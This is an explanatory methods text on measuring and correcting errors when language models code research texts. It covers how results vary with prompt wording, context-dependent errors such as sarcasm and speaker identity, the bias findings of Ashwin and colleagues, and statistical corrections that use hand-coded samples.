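Reporting results over several prompts shows directly how much they vary with the wording, and it needs no extra human codes. At the price that Gilardi and colleagues paid in 2023, less than a third of a cent per annotation, coding 10,000 texts with five prompts costs under $170. Long texts and expensive models cost more, and someone has to check that each paraphrase preserves the coding rules. A harder problem is that the result may be less clear, for example if an effect is significant with seven prompts out of ten. Requiring significance with every prompt would reduce false effects but miss more real ones. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting all the effect sizes and p-values, which at least lets readers see whether the estimates are close together.

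Reiter and colleagues propose comparing at least two designs as a minimum check. Two designs are enough to discover that a result is unstable but not to measure by how much, so a study that reports the share of texts in a category should try more. Mamaev and colleagues suggest reporting the share of labels that change under a paraphrase. For a rare category, the share of positive labels that change would also be useful.

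Averaging over prompts, or taking the majority code for each text, reduces the variance. Messing estimates that using three prompts and three judges would halve the standard error of the safety result at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Using every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. On Chatbot Arena, averaging also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

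Because the choice of model often mattered more than the wording, extra requests may be better used on a second and third model than on more paraphrases. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, taking the majority code of the 13 models raised alpha with individual human coders by 0.07 on average. Messing recommends a small pilot that combines several models and prompts to find out which choice changes the results most. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the prompts or models share.

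Studies that only compare groups may need less testing of prompt wording, because a shift that is the same in every group cancels out of the comparison. But Reiter and colleagues warn that the effect of a prompt may differ between groups. If one newspaper has more borderline articles than another because it prints more sarcasm or quotations, a change of wording will move its share of articles with a given code more than the other's. A researcher can check this by running paraphrased prompts on a sample from each group and comparing how many codes change and in which direction.

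## Errors that depend on context

Context-dependent errors are more or less likely depending on the text's subject, author, setting or unstated background. For example, a model's errors can differ between newspapers even when the prompt stays the same, and changing the prompt's wording can affect one newspaper's articles more than another's. The table sorts these errors by cause. Each row has an invented sentence that a coder has to classify as negative or not, where "negative" means that the writer criticises a person or an organisation.

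| Cause | Sentence | What the coder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | "The hospital has opened its third inquiry this year." | Three inquiries in a year suggest bad management |
| Sarcasm | "So kind of the lifts to take another day off." | The writer means the opposite |
| Specialist knowledge | "The bank restated its accounts twice." | Restating accounts means correcting earlier ones |
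| Missing conversation | "Exactly what I expected from them." | What the message replies to |
| Speaker's identity | "The best budget we could hope for from this government." | Whether the speaker supports the government |

These causes overlap. Sarcasm, for example, is often obvious only from the message before it. The same causes also affect people, so before attributing an error to the model, a researcher should check whether the human coders had information that the model lacked.

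### Unstated meaning and specialist knowledge

In Liu and colleagues' study of educators' messages, models assigned codes too often when the codes depended on a teacher's unstated purpose. Models can also assign codes too rarely when they lack relevant knowledge, as when they missed the players' shorthand in the bargaining game that Baranski and colleagues recoded.

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* tests models on a more technical subject, using 263 comments in which master's students in computer science explained whether they thought a piece of code had a security flaw. Four people had coded the comments for nine features. The comments were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised these codes. The researchers removed one person's codes at a time and had a model fill them in, using a prompt that contained definitions,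 the other people's codes and explanations of confusing cases.

The table shows kappa for six of the nine codes and the average for all nine. It covers only comments on which the human coder and a human reviewer agreed.

| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student found no flaw | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Names a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
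| Mentions a possible attack | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Relates to the specific flaw | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average of all nine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Some errors came from reading words too literally. GPT-5 treated every use of "vulnerable" as a security keyword. When one student wrote that, by elimination, no other lines seemed vulnerable, DeepSeek coded this as a comment about the specific flaw, although the student was only reporting that they had found nothing. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes took phrases like "it is likely that" as signs of uncertainty when people did not.

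A lack of security knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the failure, though. Recognising a line number takes no expertise, yet no model scored above 0.57 on the code for mentioning one. The codebook's example for that code begins "In this line" and contains no number, so the code's name was misleading. The models also had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once, and with one prompt GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable. The study had no comparison set of non-technical comments, which would have shown how much of the problem came from this setup.

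The human benchmark also overstates how closely people agree when they code independently. Kappa between coders and reviewers was 0.93 to 0.98, but the reviewers were checking codes that someone else had already assigned, which produces more agreement. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Sarcasm and missing conversations

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had 33 people, most of them with doctorates, rate 100 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, with 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven models from 2023 and 2024, one with two different prompts, rated the same sentences three times.

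Human raters agreed closely on sentiment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95) but much less on sarcasm (0.25), and the alphas among the models were the same. The models' repeated ratings were nearly identical for sentiment, but for sarcasm their intraclass correlation was only 0.30 for GPT-4 and slightly below zero for Gemini. GPT-4 also rated the texts as more sarcastic than people did, averaging 4.36 against 3.75, but the differences between raters on sarcasm were not quite statistically significant.

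The low agreement may be due more to the sentences than to the raters. "You've really outdone yourself this time" was meant to be overtly sarcastic but could equally be sincere praise. People who had seen what happened beforehand would probably have agreed much more. The sarcasm ratings also covered a narrower range than the sentiment ratings, which lowers alpha. Bojić and colleagues compared people's and models' average ratings but not their ratings of individual sentences, so the study doesn't show whether people and models found the same sentences sarcastic.

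Bojić and colleagues cite an experiment in which earlier language models detected sarcasm significantly better when they were also given the last message before a tweet. A researcher who codes replies should therefore include the preceding message in the prompt and show it to the human coders too. If only the human coders see it, the comparison reflects the effect of the missing message as well as the model's ability.

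### Errors that vary with the people interviewed

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that a model's errors can depend on who is speaking. The study used transcripts of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, question by question. The 19 codes included religious aspirations, ambitions for low or high levels of education, and whether parents knew how to achieve their goals.

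GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 coded the same answers, given a definition and four explained examples for each code. For comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding, a method they call iQual. On held-out interviews, GPT-3.5 was 90.9% accurate and iQual 96.9%. But most of the codes were rare, and the average F1 was only 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.54 for iQual.

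Ashwin and colleagues then checked whether the errors were random. For each code, they regressed the errors on the parent's refugee status, sex, education, income and other characteristics. The language models' errors were related to these characteristics for many of the codes, but iQual's errors were related to them for only one of the 19, about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. With GPT-3.5's codes, the estimate had the opposite sign and was not significant. GPT-3.5's codes also showed significantly more low ambitions for sons than for daughters, but the sociologists' codes did not. The relative frequencies of GPT-3.5's codes were also misleading. Secular aspirations were about three times as common as religious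 ones, compared with about 1.2 times in the sociologists' codes.

The study doesn't show why the errors differed between groups. The printed prompts do not mention refugee status, so the models must have been responding to something in the answers. Refugees may talk about their children's futures in ways that are rarer in the models' training text. Translation may also have contributed, because some interviews were translated from Rohingya to Bengali and then by machine to English, while others were translated only from Bengali to English. The models were also given only one question and answer at a time, although each interview had about 13 such pairs.

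The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), also covers Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion, but neither version tests anything close to the models of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors on these interviews, but the remaining errors may still depend on who was interviewed. Researchers can check this only with hand-coded texts from each group.

### Why the pattern matters more than the number of errors

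Suppose a researcher compares 500 articles from each of two newspapers, A and B, and 20% of the articles in each are negative. A model finds 90% of the negative articles in each newspaper, but it wrongly marks 2% of the other articles as negative in A and 10% in B, perhaps because B prints more sarcasm.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative articles | 100 | 100 | 200 |
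| Negative articles the model finds | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Other articles the model marks as negative | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Share the model marks as negative | 19.6% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The model's codes show a difference of 6.4 percentage points between the newspapers where none exists, even though an accuracy of 93% and a kappa of 0.80 would satisfy most reviewers. The false difference is significant on a standard test (p = 0.016), and more articles would only make it look more certain. With 5,000 from each newspaper, the p-value would be below one in a billion.

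If the same 48 false positives were spread evenly, the model would mark 22.8% of the articles in each newspaper as negative. Overall accuracy and kappa would be unchanged, but the false difference would disappear. Even a much worse model could do better in this comparison. One that found only 70% of the negative articles and wrongly marked 10% of the others in both newspapers would make twice as many errors, but it would report 22% for each. (It would also shrink a real difference to 60% of its size.)

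Uneven errors also distort analyses that use the codes as a predictor. If negative articles raise sales by the same amount at both newspapers, the effect estimated from the model's codes would be about 89% of the true effect at A and 67% at B, because a larger share of the articles the model marks as negative at B are not negative. The researcher might wrongly conclude that B's readers care less about negativity.

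Ludwig and colleagues show that, in general, when the codes are the outcome in a regression, the estimated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. In the example, the average error is −0.4 points at A and +6.0 at B, which produces the false difference of 6.4 points. Ludwig and colleagues also prove that uncorrected codes are safe to use in every possible analysis only if they match the human measurement on every text. Keeping all the errors small limits the bias but does not remove it.

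### Correcting the estimate with hand-coded texts

A researcher who hand-codes a random subsample can estimate the average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a share or an average:

corrected estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ]

The first sum runs over the N texts that the model coded, and f(Xᵢ) is the model's code for text i. The second runs over the n hand-coded texts, and Yⱼ is the human code for text j. The second term, called the rectifier, is the model's average error. This is an old idea from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator.

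Suppose the researcher hand-codes 100 random articles from each newspaper and finds 20 negative ones in each. In A's sample, the model correctly marks 18 of these as negative and wrongly marks two other articles, so its average error is zero and the estimate stays at 19.6%. In B's sample, it correctly marks 18 and wrongly marks eight, for a total of 26 instead of 20. The average error is 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 26.0% − 6.0% = 20.0%. The difference between the newspapers falls from 6.4 points to 0.4.

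The researcher has to estimate the error separately in each group, as with an offset in numerical scores. For a regression, Ludwig and colleagues recommend regressing the errors in the hand-coded sample on the main analysis's variables and subtracting the resulting coefficients from those of the main analysis. With the newspaper as the only variable, this again gives 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4.

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects each text instead of the final estimate:

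Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here ĝᵢ is a prediction of the human code, Rᵢ is 1 if someone hand-coded the text and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher would choose the text for hand-coding. The researcher then uses Ỹᵢ as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

In the example, πᵢ is 100/500, or 0.2, so each hand-coded article represents five articles. If ĝᵢ is just the model's code, an article the model wrongly marks as negative gets 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, and a negative article the model misses gets 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. These values make no sense for a single article, but they average out correctly. For newspaper B, the eight false positives lower the model's count of 130 negative articles by 40 and the two misses raise it by 10, which gives 100 out of 500, or 20%. In practice, ĝᵢ comes from a small statistical model that predicts human codes from the LLM's code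 and other information. To avoid overfitting, the researcher fits this model on one part of the hand-coded texts and applies it to another.

The corrected estimate is more honest but less precise than the model's codes appear to be:

| Codes used | Estimated difference (B − A) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes for all 1,000 articles | 6.4 points | 1.2 to 11.6 |
| Hand codes for 200 articles | 0 | −11.1 to 11.1 |
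| Both, with the correction | 0.4 | −7.8 to 8.6 |
| Hand codes for all 1,000 articles | 0 | −5.0 to 5.0 |

The corrected interval is about as narrow as the researcher would get from hand-coding 185 articles per newspaper, so using the model's codes narrows the interval about as much as hand-coding roughly 85 more articles from each newspaper would.

### What the correction assumes

The researcher has to choose the texts to hand-code at random, and each text must have a known probability above zero of being chosen. The probabilities may differ, so she can oversample texts that the model marks as positive. But she can't hand-code only the texts on which several models disagree, because the other texts would then have no chance of being chosen.

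The hand-coded texts also have to come from the corpus under study. Egami and colleagues say their method does not cover texts that become available only after the hand-coding, so a correction estimated from this year's articles may be wrong for next year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of differences between the hand-coded texts and the rest.

The model's codes must not depend on the hand-coded texts, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses. If the researcher developed the prompt on those texts, the correction for the model's errors would be too small, so the hand-coded texts must be held out from prompt development.

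Both methods treat the human codes as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a common arrangement in which two people code a sample and an adjudicator reviews part of it. It applies the correction twice, first using the adjudicator's codes to correct the two coders' codes, then using those corrected codes to correct the model's.

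In the experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the adjudicator's codes alone, provided the two coders' work was informative. The adjudicator must also review some texts on which the coders agree, a step many teams skip, because two coders can make the same mistake. The method still defines the truth as whatever the adjudicator would decide.

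### How well the correction works

Egami and colleagues first simulated an analysis without a correction. Although the model was 90% accurate, the usual 95% intervals contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. The researchers then estimated how common categories were in 17 datasets of about 500 texts, using an open model from 2023 and 100 hand-coded texts. The table shows three of these datasets, with typical error given as the root mean squared error in percentage points.

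| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias, model only | Typical error, hand codes only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 points | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, even for toxicity, where the model was hardly better than guessing. But a poor model adds almost no information to the hand codes, and the gains for the other two tasks were equal to about 35 more hand-coded texts.

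Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on bills from the US Congress whose topics trained people had already coded. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human codes for 250 of them and had four OpenAI models, up to GPT-5 mini, label the rest. The corrected coefficients were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and on average more accurate than those from the 250 human codes alone. Results were similar with 125 human codes. The bills and their codes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the gain in precision could be smaller on a new corpus.

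Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found less consistent results in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They compared both methods with expert codes alone on four datasets coded by BERT, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prediction-powered inference was always somewhat better than expert codes alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually better still, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert codes alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes, while 100 or 125 were enough in the other studies. This study probably needed more because it estimated five numbers at once in a logistic regression.

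The correction can also make estimates less precise for rare categories. Suppose 1% of texts are positive and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly marks 10% of the rest. The model's errors then vary far more than the human codes do, so the simple formula gives an interval about three times as wide as the one from hand codes alone. A method that learns how much weight to give the model's codes avoids this, but its interval would be only slightly narrower than the one from hand codes alone. Baumann and colleagues tested confidence-driven inference, which learns such a weight and uses unequal sampling probabilities. Wider intervals would explain their warning that corrections miss more real effects.

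A researcher should therefore calculate how many hand codes a study needs before starting it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that treating the model's codes as human codes makes a study look more likely to detect an effect than it is. The paper provides formulas and software for this calculation, given the size of the corpus.

### When there are no human codes to use

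Ludwig and colleagues distinguish two reasons for having no hand-coded sample. One is that careful readers could produce codes the researcher would trust, but only with time or money. They consider this a poor excuse, since a small sample is enough. Researchers also can't use one set of codes to correct another by assuming that the errors of different prompts or models are unrelated, because models share many of their mistakes.

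In other cases, the researcher can't say what a correct code would be, even in principle. If she defines the concept as whatever a particular model returns with a particular prompt, there is no error by definition, but changing the model or prompt changes the concept and may change the finding. In one application, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each. The estimated relationship between the labels and later share prices varied in size, and even in direction, depending on the model and prompt.

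They recommend comparing the model's codes with the experts' codes and studying the differences to work out what the concept means. For texts that really allow two codes, the range Nakamura and colleagues propose is more suitable than a correction.
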